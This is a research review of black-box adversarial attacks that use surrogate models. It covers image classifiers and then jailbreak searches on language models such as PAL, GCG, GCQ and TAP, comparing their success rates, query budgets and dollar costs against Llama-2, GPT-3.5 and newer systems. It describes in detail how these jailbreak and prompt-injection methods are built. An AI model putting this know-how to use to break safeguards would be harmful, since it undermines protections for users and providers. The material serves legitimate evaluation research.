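| Djilani and colleagues: success of ensemble search | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Awad and colleagues: images misclassified after transfer | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |

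The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The last row also includes images that the target would have misclassified without any attack, which make up roughly a third of the total for the robust targets.

All three studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Awad and colleagues offer a possible reason, which is that robust models may rely on similar parts of a picture. They mapped which parts influenced each model's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients directly and found that those of robust targets agreed better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different, which in the theory corresponds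 to a larger α for robust surrogates.

Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did much worse in two of the studies and slightly better in the third. Differences in the strength of the adversarial training may explain this. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 and then attacked with changes of up to 16, so their surrogates were only mildly robust. Djilani and colleagues used models built to withstand much stronger attacks, and they caution that their findings may not extend to mildly robust ones.

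Awad and colleagues tested only transfer attacks, without a query-only or hybrid arm, so their results do not measure how much a surrogate helps. Djilani and colleagues included Square, a query-only attack. On a robust ResNet-50, Square succeeded on 16.1% of images, compared with 2.8% for the ensemble search with ordinary surrogates and 3.6% for TREMBA, another hybrid. On Swin-L, one of the most robust classifiers available, Square succeeded on 8.7%. The ensemble search reached only 1.3% there with ordinary surrogates but 12.6% with robust ones, though one of the robust surrogates was a smaller version of the target from the same developers. These gaps are only suggestive evidence of the effect of surrogates, because the attacks also differ in other ways. They do show that a hybrid attack with the wrong surrogates can succeed far less often than a query-only attack.

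An attacker may not know whether the target is robust. Combining ordinary and robust surrogates doesn't solve the problem, at least in the simple way Suya and colleagues tried. With all five CIFAR10 surrogates together, 63.5% of images transferred to the ordinary target but only 9.5% to the robust one, probably because the ordinary surrogates are easier to fool and so dominate the sum of the losses. They suggest trying different sets of surrogates on the first few images and keeping the set that transfers best.

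### Retraining the surrogates on the target's answers

If a surrogate has to resemble the target, retraining it on the target's answers should help. Suya and colleagues collected the images that the query attack produced as it moved towards the target's boundary, and retrained the surrogates on these images and the target's labels for them. They did this after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR10, but did not try it on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

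On MNIST, retraining the surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries per success from 282 to 194 and NES's from 1,000 to 671. Even against a robust MNIST model, where very few attacks succeed, NES needed about a quarter fewer queries. The retrained surrogates had themselves become harder to fool, which may have made them more similar to the robust target.

Retraining the surrogates made the attack on the ordinary CIFAR10 target worse. AutoZOOM's queries rose from 276 to 459, and the share of new images that transferred fell from 65.6% to 19.7%. Suya and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suspect that the images from an attack are too similar, since each search produces many near-copies of a single photograph. Mixing in ordinary photographs or leaving some surrogates unchanged might prevent the damage, but they did not test either. Cai and colleagues, surveying later attacks that retrain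 their surrogates, describe the improvement as very slight.

### Choosing the easiest images first

Averages over a fixed set of images describe an attacker who wants to alter all of them. An attacker who needs only a few successes, from any of the images, can start with the easiest. To find these, Suya and colleagues ranked the images by how many surrogates each one fooled and how few steps that took, then submitted them to the target in that order. If too few succeeded, they ranked the failures by the target's loss, already known from the first query, and ran AutoZOOM on the most promising.

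The query-only attack can also rank images, by submitting each original once and starting with those that have the lowest loss. The table gives the total queries needed for a given number of successes. For the robust CIFAR10 target, the surrogates are the ordinary ones that saved only 3.8% on average.

| Target and successes wanted | No surrogates, random order | No surrogates, easiest first | Surrogates, random order | Surrogates, easiest first |
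|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR10, 10 of 1,000 | 25,005 | 1,070 | 24,054 | 20 |
| Robust CIFAR10, 100 of 1,000 | 261,883 | 3,502 | 251,917 | 826 |
| ImageNet, 1 of 100 | 22,178 | 32,490 | 15,046 | 28 |
| ImageNet, 10 of 100 | 421,365 | 257,594 | 285,855 | 78,844 |

When the attacker tries images in random order, the surrogates hardly change the number of queries needed against the robust target. If the attacker starts with the easiest images, the surrogates reduce the queries needed for ten successes from 1,070 to about 20. Most of the 1,070 queries come from submitting all 1,000 images once to rank them, and the surrogates can rank them without any queries. The saving shrinks as the attacker seeks more successes, falling to about three quarters of the queries for 100 successes.

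On ImageNet, ranking the original photographs by the target's loss was unreliable, and it was worse than random order when the attacker needed only one success. Ranking by loss worked better once the images had been altered to fool the surrogates. Suya and colleagues suggest that ImageNet models fit natural photographs so closely that their scores on unaltered ones are a poor guide to how hard each will be to attack.

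Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations based on the average number of queries per image can therefore overstate how many queries an attack needs by orders of magnitude. This applies when any success will do, for example when someone has many interchangeable images to get past a filter. An attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified has to make as many queries as that photograph requires.

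## What reviews of black-box attacks found about fair comparison

Estimates of how much a surrogate helps in attacks on image classifiers vary widely, partly because researchers gave their attacks different resources. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) examined how much this matters in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, sorted them by what the attacker needs, and reran some under matched conditions. Suya and two of these colleagues, Tian and Evans, had also worked on the 2019 hybrid experiments.

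### Half the combinations had no attacks

The review records whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input and, if so, whether the target returns only the winning label, the scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all labels. It also records whether the attacker's images match the target's training data not at all, partly or fully, and whether there are enough of them to train a useful model. The review classifies a downloaded surrogate by the data its developers used, so someone who attacks one ImageNet classifier with another has fully matching data, even if they have no images themselves.

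This gives 24 combinations, 12 of which contained no attacks. Only one paper had designed an attack for interfaces that return the top few scores, although many commercial services work this way. Nobody had studied an attacker who has many images but whose images match the target's data only partly or not at all. Suya, Suri and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can collect pictures from the internet but few people can sample a company's private data.

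The hybrids that start from pretrained surrogates, about a dozen in all, assumed that the target returns all its scores and that the surrogates learned from the same kind of data as the target. Both assumptions favour the attacker, so most of the evidence for hybrids up to 2023 came from unusually good conditions. The label-only experiments of Ma and colleagues came later.

### The same surrogates, used more simply

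The central experiment re-examines ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack that Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Diversity can be Transferred*. ODS-RGF estimates the target's gradient from queries, but instead of choosing its search directions at random, it uses gradients that push the surrogates' outputs in varied ways. It needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, a query-only method that changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that bring the target closer to an error.

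But ODS-RGF used surrogates and Square did not, so Suya, Suri and colleagues built Hybrid-Square, which first tries a transfer attack with the same four surrogates and then runs Square only on the images where that attack fails.

| Attack | Use of the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Transfer attempt before the search | 100% | 117 |

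Square and Hybrid-Square use the same search and both always succeed, so the 95% reduction in queries with Hybrid-Square comes from the surrogates. This is good evidence for hybrids, but it weakens the case for ODS-RGF. Hybrid-Square uses the same surrogates more simply and needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF, and Suya and colleagues had already published the idea in 2019. The new search directions in ODS-RGF seemed to be an advance when the comparison was with Square alone.

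In another test, Tashiro and colleagues did give ODS-RGF and its rival P-RGF one surrogate each. They also combined ODS-RGF with a transfer attack and found the result comparable to TREMBA, another hybrid. The 2023 comparison leaves out that combination, so it can't show whether the varied directions still help after a transfer attack has been tried.

The averages also don't show how Hybrid-Square saves its queries. If every image that failed to transfer still took 2,317 queries, about 95% of the images must have transferred directly. With less similar surrogates, the saving could be much smaller. The sample size is unclear too. Suya, Suri and colleagues describe a set of 100 images for their experiments, but a success rate of 97.7% can't come from attacking 100 images once each.

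### More feedback, worse results

If an interface returns only the top score, an attacker who wants a particular label can't see that label's score until it becomes the top prediction. Attacks for this setting therefore start from a photograph that already has the wanted label and gradually make it look more like the original image. Suya, Suri and colleagues adapted Square to work this way and allowed it 100,000 queries. It clearly beat the only existing attack for such interfaces, but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label.

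Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore it. The result means that nobody had yet found a good way to use the score. The information is clearly valuable, since with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to all the scores almost always succeeded.

The same reasoning applies to surrogates. An attacker who has a surrogate can ignore it and run a query-only attack, so when a hybrid loses to a query-only attack, as some did against robust classifiers, it either uses its surrogate badly or has a weaker search. When a hybrid wins in a little-studied setting, the query-only attack it beat may be a poor one.

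### Counting computing time

Query counts leave out the work the attacker does on the surrogate. Most papers on transfer attacks limit this work to a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues argue that a real attacker would continue for as long as it helped and would care about the total time and cost. They ran 11 transfer attacks on the classifier DenseNet-201 for 30 minutes per batch of five images. One of them, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after 40 steps but on nearly 80% after running longer. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. A hybrid can therefore look better than a pure transfer attack only because the experimenter stopped the transfer attack too early.

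An attacker can't easily tell from the surrogates when to stop. The attacks fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On one robust target, success peaked after about 10 steps even though the loss on the surrogates kept changing. A hybrid attacker could address this by using a few queries to test images from different stages of the run on the target.

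Query-only attacks can also rank differently when they are compared by computing time instead of number of queries. In a label-only test, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query by modelling the results so far, did best when queries were scarce, so it would suit an attacker who faces rate limits. A simpler attack called RayS did best for a given amount of computing time and would suit an attacker with unlimited queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, but they give no computing time for Hybrid-Square, so it is unknown how much computation the attack needed in addition to its 117 queries.

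An attacker without a suitable surrogate may have to build one. The review mentions a method that copies a CIFAR10 classifier through its interface without any training data, using at least 4 million queries. The attacker makes these queries only once, but downloading a model avoids them. Query counts per image don't include this advantage of open weights.

### Results collected from separate papers

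*Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) compiles the published results of 20 attacks without rerunning them. It groups the attacks mainly by the feedback each one needs, so the hybrids P-RGF and TREMBA appear alongside query-only attacks that also use scores.

Their main contribution is a way to check whether two success rates are comparable, based on whether a success required a wrong label, whether the attack had a query budget, and whether the change to the image had a size limit. Only two of the 20 attacks had to meet all three conditions. For example, Square's 92.2% success rate on Inception-v3 isn't directly comparable to the 100% quoted for another attack, ZO-ADMM, because only Square had to respect a size limit.

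The collected results include several for Square and P-RGF on the same classifiers. The table shows success rates and average queries for untargeted attacks.

| Target | Size limit | Square (query-only) | P-RGF (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 per pixel value for both | 100%, 73 queries | 99.6%, 388 queries |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 per pixel value for both | 99.7%, 197 queries | 97.3%, 812 queries |
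| Inception-v3 | Overall change of 5 for Square, about 16.4 for P-RGF | 92.2%, 1,100 queries | 98.1%, 745 queries |

When both attacks may change the image by the same amount, the hybrid needs four to five times as many queries as the query-only attack. It does better only in the last row, where it may change the image more than three times as much. Yet Cheng and colleagues had shown that P-RGF needs far fewer queries than the same search without a surrogate. Both results can be true because Square is a better search than the one P-RGF uses, so a surrogate can improve P-RGF's search without making it as efficient as Square.

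Figures copied from other papers also need checking. Mahmood and colleagues give ZO-ADMM's success rate as 100% in their text and 98% in their table. They also list 452 queries for one P-RGF test on ResNet-50, while Cheng and colleagues report 265 in their main results. The higher figure may come from another version of the method or the paper.

### Matched tests on language models

*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 jailbreak attacks on 11 language models with the same 100 harmful requests and the same main judge. The review was first posted in October 2025 and has since been extended to 272 studies. Its classification includes a category for attacks that use surrogates, such as PAL, but none of the 20 tested attacks belongs to it. The tests therefore can't measure how much a surrogate helps, though they show how much other choices affect the results.

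One of these choices is the attacker model, which writes the prompts. Hong and colleagues ran the same attack on Qwen3-8B with four attacker models. It succeeded on 27% of requests with Qwen3-8B itself as the attacker, 42% with GPT-5.2, 44% with GPT-4o mini and 61% with Vicuna-13B. The two GPT models refused to help with 12 to 14% of the requests, which lowered their success rates. If a hybrid and a query-only attack used different attacker models, a gap of this size could easily be mistaken for a benefit of the surrogate.

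The average for a group of attacks can depend heavily on one method. Hong and colleagues found that attacks that disguise the request had an advantage of 2.3 percentage points on closed models, but leaving out a single method turned this into a deficit of 1.7 points. An average over all hybrid attacks would have the same weakness because so few exist for language models. Xu and colleagues judge 13 attacks on seven measures rather than on success rate alone, which describes each attack more fully but doesn't isolate the effect of one component.

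The tests also suggest a problem with small surrogates. In 20.3% of cases, the open models, most of them with 6 to 8 billion parameters, answered a harmful request when it was put plainly but not after an attack had disguised it. The figure for the closed models was 4.2%. Sometimes the open model failed to understand the disguised request. An attacker who used such a model to filter prompts might throw away some that a more capable target would understand and answer.

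### Faults to look for

Unequal feedback and different search algorithms are usually easy to spot, because papers describe both. If a hybrid attack receives scores while the query-only attack receives only labels, or if only one of them uses the Square attack, the difference in their results has more than one cause. Running the same search with and without the surrogate, on the same interface, avoids both problems.

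Attacks can have unequal budgets even in a carefully matched test. Hong and colleagues kept each attack's own limits, and PAIR averaged one logged query per request. It succeeded on 10% of requests to closed models. Chao and colleagues had allowed it 90 queries, so this result is weak evidence of how well PAIR works with a full budget. The logs may also count calls to helper models, which makes them an unreliable measure of queries to the target.

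Changing how replies are judged can produce even larger gaps. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same saved replies. It marked 3 to 18% of them as harmful, depending on the attacker model, when given the original request as context, and 83 to 94% when given the attack prompt instead. Vicuna ranked first among the attacker models by the first measure and third by the second. Nobody had checked these labels against human judgments.

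With enough queries, almost every attack succeeds in untargeted tests, so success rates reveal little about how the attacks differ. In one untargeted test by Suya, Suri and colleagues, the Square attack's first query, which is random noise, already fooled the target on about 35% of images. The differences are clearer under harder conditions. Against one robust classifier, the success rates of the best and worst transfer attacks were about 30 percentage points apart.

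Small samples make modest benefits hard to detect. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate sets of 100 requests, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Using the same requests for both attacks makes smaller gaps much easier to detect. Suppose the attacks' results differ on only 10 of the 100 requests, and the hybrid succeeds on 9 of those. The gap is 8 points, but if the attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

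## The PAL experiment: the same language-model attack with and without a surrogate

Few researchers have tested a hybrid attack on a language model by removing only the surrogate. The clearest early test comes from PAL, an attack that Sitawarin and colleagues built in early 2024. They ran it on Llama-2-7B with a surrogate, then again with random suggestions in place of the surrogate's. Their targets date from 2023, so the success rates don't show how well the attack would work on current systems, but measuring a surrogate's benefit requires this kind of comparison.

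### GCG, the token search behind PAL

PAL adapts GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues designed for models whose weights the attacker has. The attacker adds a suffix of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful request, then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The search targets only the opening because a model that starts to comply will often go on to give the harmful answer.

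With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible single-token changes, far too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then picks 512 changes from the shortlists at random, runs each through the model to get its exact loss, and keeps the best. A standard run has 500 steps, or 256,000 tests.

The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap, because a swap jumps from one point to another in the model's internal representation of tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes one resulting error, in which GCG's ranking favours long jumps and can place a distant token above a nearer one in a better direction.

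GCG can tolerate such errors because it uses the exact loss to choose which change to keep. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore runs GCG with a predicted gradient, which only has to get enough useful tokens onto the shortlists. PAL uses the surrogate's gradient for the same purpose.

### How PAL uses the surrogate

PAL begins with an attack on the surrogate alone, which produces a starting suffix. At each step, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to generate 128 variations of the suffix and keeps the 32 with the lowest loss on the surrogate. The attacker sends only these to the target, and the one with the lowest loss there becomes the suffix for the next step. The attacker can also retrain the surrogate on the target's answers during the attack.

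To measure the target's loss, the attacker needed the probability of each token in the wanted reply opening. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which often left out the one the attacker needed. Sitawarin and colleagues could recover a missing probability with a second query. But the openings averaged about 18 tokens, so at up to two queries per token, fully scoring 32 suffixes could take 1,152 queries, and a limit of 25,000 queries would be reached after 21 steps. They therefore scored each opening token by token and dropped a suffix once the reply departed from the wanted text, so a poor suffix might use only one or two queries.

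RAL, the version without a surrogate, scores suffixes in the same way and also submits 32 variations per step, but chooses them at random. The paper doesn't make clear which suffix RAL starts from. It says that RAL removes the surrogate completely, but lists only the proposal and filtering steps as removed. If RAL started from plain filler text, the comparison measures the combined benefit of the starting suffix, the gradient and the filter. If it kept PAL's starting suffix, the comparison leaves out part of the surrogate's contribution.

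### 48% against 26% on Llama-2-7B

The test used 50 harmful requests from the collection Zou and colleagues had published, with up to 25,000 queries for each. The surrogate was Vicuna-7B. Llama-2-7B also has open weights, but the attack could use only the information OpenAI's interface would have returned.

Two of the researchers independently read the answer from every step and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a request as a success if any answer was clearly harmful and could help someone pursue the harmful goal, though they note that such answers were often too vague for a non-expert to act on. They also recorded how often the model reproduced the target opening word for word.

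| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Harmful answer | Exact opening | Average cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL (no surrogate) | 26% | 10% | $0.60 |
| PAL, surrogate unchanged | 48% | 38% | $1.54 |
| PAL, surrogate retrained | 42% | 36% | $1.93 |

With the surrogate unchanged, the measured benefit is 22 percentage points, or 11 more successes out of 50. The 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40 points. With the retrained surrogate, the measured benefit is 16 points with a similar margin, so the true benefit could be zero.

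These margins are calculated as if the two attacks had used separate sets of requests, but both used the same 50. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many requests both attacks succeeded on, which the paper does not report. If PAL succeeded on every request that RAL did, then PAL alone succeeded on 11 requests and RAL alone on none, and chance would produce all 11 going the same way about once in 1,000 trials. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different requests, the split is 24 to 13 in PAL's favour, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

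The gap in exact openings is larger, at 28 ± 16 points. The search is designed to produce these openings, so the evidence that the surrogate improved the search is stronger than the evidence that it led to more harmful answers. Vicuna-7B was also a favourable surrogate because its developers had built this version from Llama 2.

### Queries and money

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack on a language model costs. Providers charge by the token, and an attack may also need other models that cost money to run. The team therefore estimated each attack's full cost in dollars at January 2024 prices. For PAL, 1,000 queries cost about 5.8 cents in API fees and 8.6 cents in GPU time for the surrogate. RAL has only the API fees, so a RAL query costs 40% as much as a PAL query.

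The costs in the table are averages over successful attacks only. We can include failures by assuming that each one used all 25,000 queries. RAL's average number of queries isn't in the paper, but an average cost of $0.60 at 5.8 cents per 1,000 queries implies about 10,300 queries per successful attack.

| Measure | RAL | PAL, surrogate unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per success, leaving out failures | about 10,300 | 10,700 |
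| Queries per success, counting failures | about 81,000 | about 38,000 |
| Cost per success, counting failures | about $4.70 | about $5.40 |

By this estimate, the surrogate more than halved the number of queries per success but slightly raised the cost. PAL would have been the cheaper attack if the API had cost about 30% more and GPU prices had stayed the same. Against a target ten times as expensive to query, PAL would have cost roughly half as much per success as RAL.

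Nobody compared the two attacks at equal spending. The $3.60 that pays for 25,000 queries with PAL would have paid for about 62,000 with RAL. The extra queries might have turned some of RAL's failures into successes, or its search might already have stalled. The 22-point difference therefore measures the benefit to an attacker with a limited number of queries, and the benefit under a fixed budget may be different.

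In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) count the total arithmetic operations an attack needs. This count is unaffected by price changes and includes work done on helper models. But neither operations nor dollars measure how much suspicious traffic the provider sees, which may matter more to an attacker who fears losing an account.

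### GPT-3.5: a comparison with a different attack

The 2024 experiments also covered the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the comparison was with TAP, a query-only attack by Mehrotra and colleagues. In TAP, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, a judge model scores them, and the attacker model develops the most promising ones. The table lists success rates, average queries per successful attack, and average cost.

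| Target | TAP | PAL, surrogate unchanged | PAL, surrogate retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June version | 80%, 23 queries, $1.34 | 78%, 1,700 queries, $0.24 | 84%, 2,800 queries, $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, November version | 58%, 29 queries, $1.68 | 70%, 3,700 queries, $0.53 | 74%, 6,100 queries, $0.88 |

PAL's best success rate is higher than TAP's on both versions, but neither lead is statistically significant. On the June version, PAL succeeded on two more requests out of 50. TAP's 80% there also comes from its own developers, who labelled only the answer their judge model rated highest for each request. The PAL team looked through all the answers, which gave PAL more chances to be counted as successful. For the November version, the PAL team ran TAP themselves and labelled both attacks the same way. PAL's lead there is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 18.

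TAP and PAL also differ too much for a gap between their results to show how much the surrogate helps. RAL would have been the right comparison, but Sitawarin and colleagues skipped some tests to limit costs and did not run it on GPT-3.5. By their estimate, a full run on 50 requests would have cost about $75 in API fees.

The missing test matters because PAL often succeeded without reaching its stated goal. Only 6 of its 37 successes on the November version reproduced the intended opening. In the rest, the model gave a harmful answer that began differently. PAL generates a longer answer at the end of every step, and one harmful answer is enough for a success, so each step is effectively another attempt with a slightly different prompt. Random changes to the prompt would also have produced many attempts, and perhaps many of the same successes.

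A full run of PAL made about 270 times as many queries to the target as a full run of TAP, but it cost a third less. The TAP run made about 92 queries and cost $5.34, of which $4.21 paid for GPT-4 as the judge and only 2 cents paid for the target.

### Retraining the surrogate

Retraining the surrogate lowered PAL's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 6 points and raised it on the two versions of GPT-3.5 by 6 and 4 points. Each change amounts to two or three requests. Across all three targets, PAL succeeded 98 times out of 150 with the original surrogate and 100 times with the retrained one. The number of exact openings fell from 41 to 33.

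Successful attacks needed 25% to 65% more queries with retraining than without it. The published costs rise in the same proportion because they are based on the same price per query for both versions, so they do not separate out the GPU time spent on retraining.

Retraining appeared to make the surrogate a better imitation of its target. In runs against a Llama-2 model, the loss on the original surrogate rose or levelled off while the loss on the target fell. With retraining, both losses fell together. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore believe that retraining generally helps, but their success rates didn't consistently improve.

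The two losses probably move in opposite directions because the plots include only the suffix that did best on the target at each step. The surrogate may rank a typical batch of suffixes fairly well and still be wrong about the best ones. If it had ranked suffixes backwards in general, filtering with it should have made PAL worse than RAL.

A low loss on the surrogate can also be misleading. Across runs with different settings and no retraining, the target's loss was lowest when the surrogate's loss was about 0.75. Runs that pushed the surrogate's loss lower tended to do worse on the target, probably because the suffixes had overfitted to the surrogate.

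### How much gradients matter in a token search

If the target's own gradient adds little to a token search, a surrogate's gradient can hardly be the main source of PAL's advantage. Sitawarin and colleagues tested how much the target's gradient helps by running GCG++, an improved version of GCG with full access to the target, on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ produced the exact opening for 94% of requests with gradients and 78% with random proposals. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached only 56%.

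The 16-point difference between 94% and 78% may not be due to the gradient alone, because the random version used GCG's standard loss, while GCG++ normally uses another. The difference may also be smaller, since another table in the paper gives 88% for GCG++ after 1,000 steps, which would reduce it to 10 points, within the margin of error. A change to GCG unrelated to gradients had a larger effect: matching the wanted opening to the format in which the model normally begins its replies raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76%.

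PAL gained 28 points in exact openings from an imperfect surrogate, while the target's own gradient added at most 16 for GCG++. GCG++ tested about 512,000 suffixes in 1,000 steps, and with that many attempts a random search finds many good changes without a gradient. PAL had only 25,000 queries, so good suggestions mattered more. Surrogates also helped most in the image experiments when queries were scarce. PAL also used its surrogate to filter suffixes and probably to supply a better start than RAL had, and either could have contributed to the gain.

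Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested the effect of the gradient alone more carefully. They studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else. On 50 examples, they ran GCG with and without the gradient, using the same starting suffixes and equal numbers of steps and candidates. The average difference in the final loss was close to zero. In single runs, one version often did much better than the other, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers averaged several runs per example. Someone who runs each attack only once could easily mistake random variation for a benefit of the gradient or of a surrogate.

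*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. With 250,000 tests per request on Llama-2-7B, a basic random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the variation between runs. The paper's full method, RAILS, reached 80% without gradients. Most of the improvement came from saving suffixes from different stages of the search rather than only the one with the lowest loss. Low loss means the model is likely to begin its reply as the attacker wants, but it may still refuse a sentence later.

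Random search did even better when Boreiko and colleagues compared PRS, a random-search method, with GCG. PRS succeeded on 82% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 95% to Llama-3-8B, compared with 36% and 9% for GCG. But PRS places its suffix inside a long handwritten prompt that GCG doesn't have, so these gaps don't show that gradients are useless.

*Claudini* (2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of gradients. It compares 33 existing methods on five open models, giving each method the same amount of compute. The task was to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, and the comparison removed features designed specifically for jailbreaks, including PRS's handwritten prompt. GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, against 12.33 for PRS and 13.01 for RAILS (lower is better). The top-ranked methods all used gradients.

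The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A compliant opening is ordinary text that a model can easily produce, so many suffixes may work and a random search has a fair chance of finding one. A string of random tokens is extremely unlikely to begin with, and few suffixes will produce it. If this explanation is right, gradients should matter more against models that strongly resist jailbreaks. However, the results of Pandya and colleagues, whose test followed the standard evaluation of defended models, do not fit that pattern.

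*Claudini* also includes a rare test of a surrogate as a filter. Probe Sampling adds a small second model to GCG to screen out poor candidates before the larger target processes them. With equal compute, this lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 4.10 and improved results on four of the five targets. The benefit is small compared with the variation between runs. The attacker also has the target's weights, so the benefit comes from saving computation.

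Tuning made a larger difference than the filter. An automated search for better settings lowered GCG's loss from 4.43 to 3.26, and the best algorithms written by AI agents reached 1.85. A fair test of a surrogate would therefore require tuning the attack separately with and without it. For PAL and RAL, Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number of suffixes per step and found no clear effect, but this is only one of the attacks' settings.

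### Successors on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between PAL and RAL on a model from 2025 or 2026. The most similar attack is GCQ, also from 2024, which combines GCG with queries to the target. PAL requires score access, which some large providers did not offer even in 2024.

Work on token search has continued, mostly on models whose weights the attacker holds. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists successors to GCG that change the desired reply, the starting suffix or the position of the added tokens. Its own method runs several short searches instead of one long one. All of these methods could improve the surrogate stage of a hybrid attack, but this work does not measure how much a surrogate helps an attacker who can already query the target.

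*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), to which Sitawarin was a main contributor, calls current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. The paper's reason is that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to turn a gradient into a better prompt.

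Query-only attacks that rewrite whole prompts have since become much more efficient. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed feedback from a judge to decide whether to refine a prompt or switch to another strategy. With only 10 queries to the target per request, the attack succeeded in 89.8% of cases on average across five open models and two sets of requests. The success rates aren't comparable with PAL's because the targets and judges differ. But PAL's surrogate was useful largely because token search needs thousands of queries, and a surrogate can save few queries in an attack that needs only ten.

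*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares guidance from a surrogate with guidance from the target in image attacks on current models that accept both pictures and text. The attack uses a model's answers to decide how to alter an image. One version gets these answers from the target, and the other gets them from Qwen3-VL, an open model, without querying the target while preparing the image.

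| Target | Guided by the target's answers | Guided by Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 64% |

The surrogate replaced all the preparatory queries at a loss of 4 to 6 percentage points. PAL and RAL instead test how much a surrogate helps when the attacker keeps querying the target.

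## The GCQ experiments: how similar the surrogate must be

PAL's surrogate was closely related to its target. Someone attacking a closed model usually can't download a model that similar, so the value of open weights depends partly on how well less similar surrogates work. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tested surrogates with several degrees of similarity to the target. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), also adapts the GCG token search.

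### A search for exact strings

GCQ succeeds only if the model reproduces a chosen string word for word, which is a stricter goal than in the PAL experiment, where any clearly harmful answer counted as a success. The test strings were 574 harmful sentences published by Zou and colleagues. Control over the exact wording would matter to someone who wants a model connected to other software to issue a particular command.

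Methods that work well as jailbreaks can fail almost completely at producing exact strings. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and ran it on Vicuna 7B. It produced one of the 574 strings in one mode and none in the other, although its suffixes were more than three times as long as GCQ's. Exact strings have since become easier to obtain. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports success rates above 95% on Llama-3.1 8B with an attacker model trained for the purpose.

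GCQ is a best-first search. The attacker keeps a list of the best prompts found so far, takes the best unexplored one and makes thousands of copies, each with one random token changed. The attacker computes the loss of every copy on the surrogate and sends the target only the copies with the lowest losses. Those with a low enough loss on the target replace the worst prompts on the list. Unlike PAL, which uses the surrogate's gradient to propose changes, GCQ needs only the surrogate's losses.

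A new prompt is useful only if it beats the worst one on the list, so the attacker can stop scoring it once its loss exceeds that prompt's. This cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

### From 0% to 79.1% on open models

In the open-model tests, the attacker could try up to 256,000 prompts on the target for each string. Hayase and colleagues describe these runs as GCG with the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's. In these runs, therefore, the attacker used the surrogate to shortlist tokens by gradient rather than to rank prompts by loss.

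| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 0% |
| Transfer | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | 0% |
| Hybrid | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 38.8% |
| Hybrid | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 79.1% |

Both attacks use the 13B surrogate, so the rise from 0% to 38.8% shows how much the queries add. To measure how much the surrogate adds, the table would also need a row for the same search with random shortlists.

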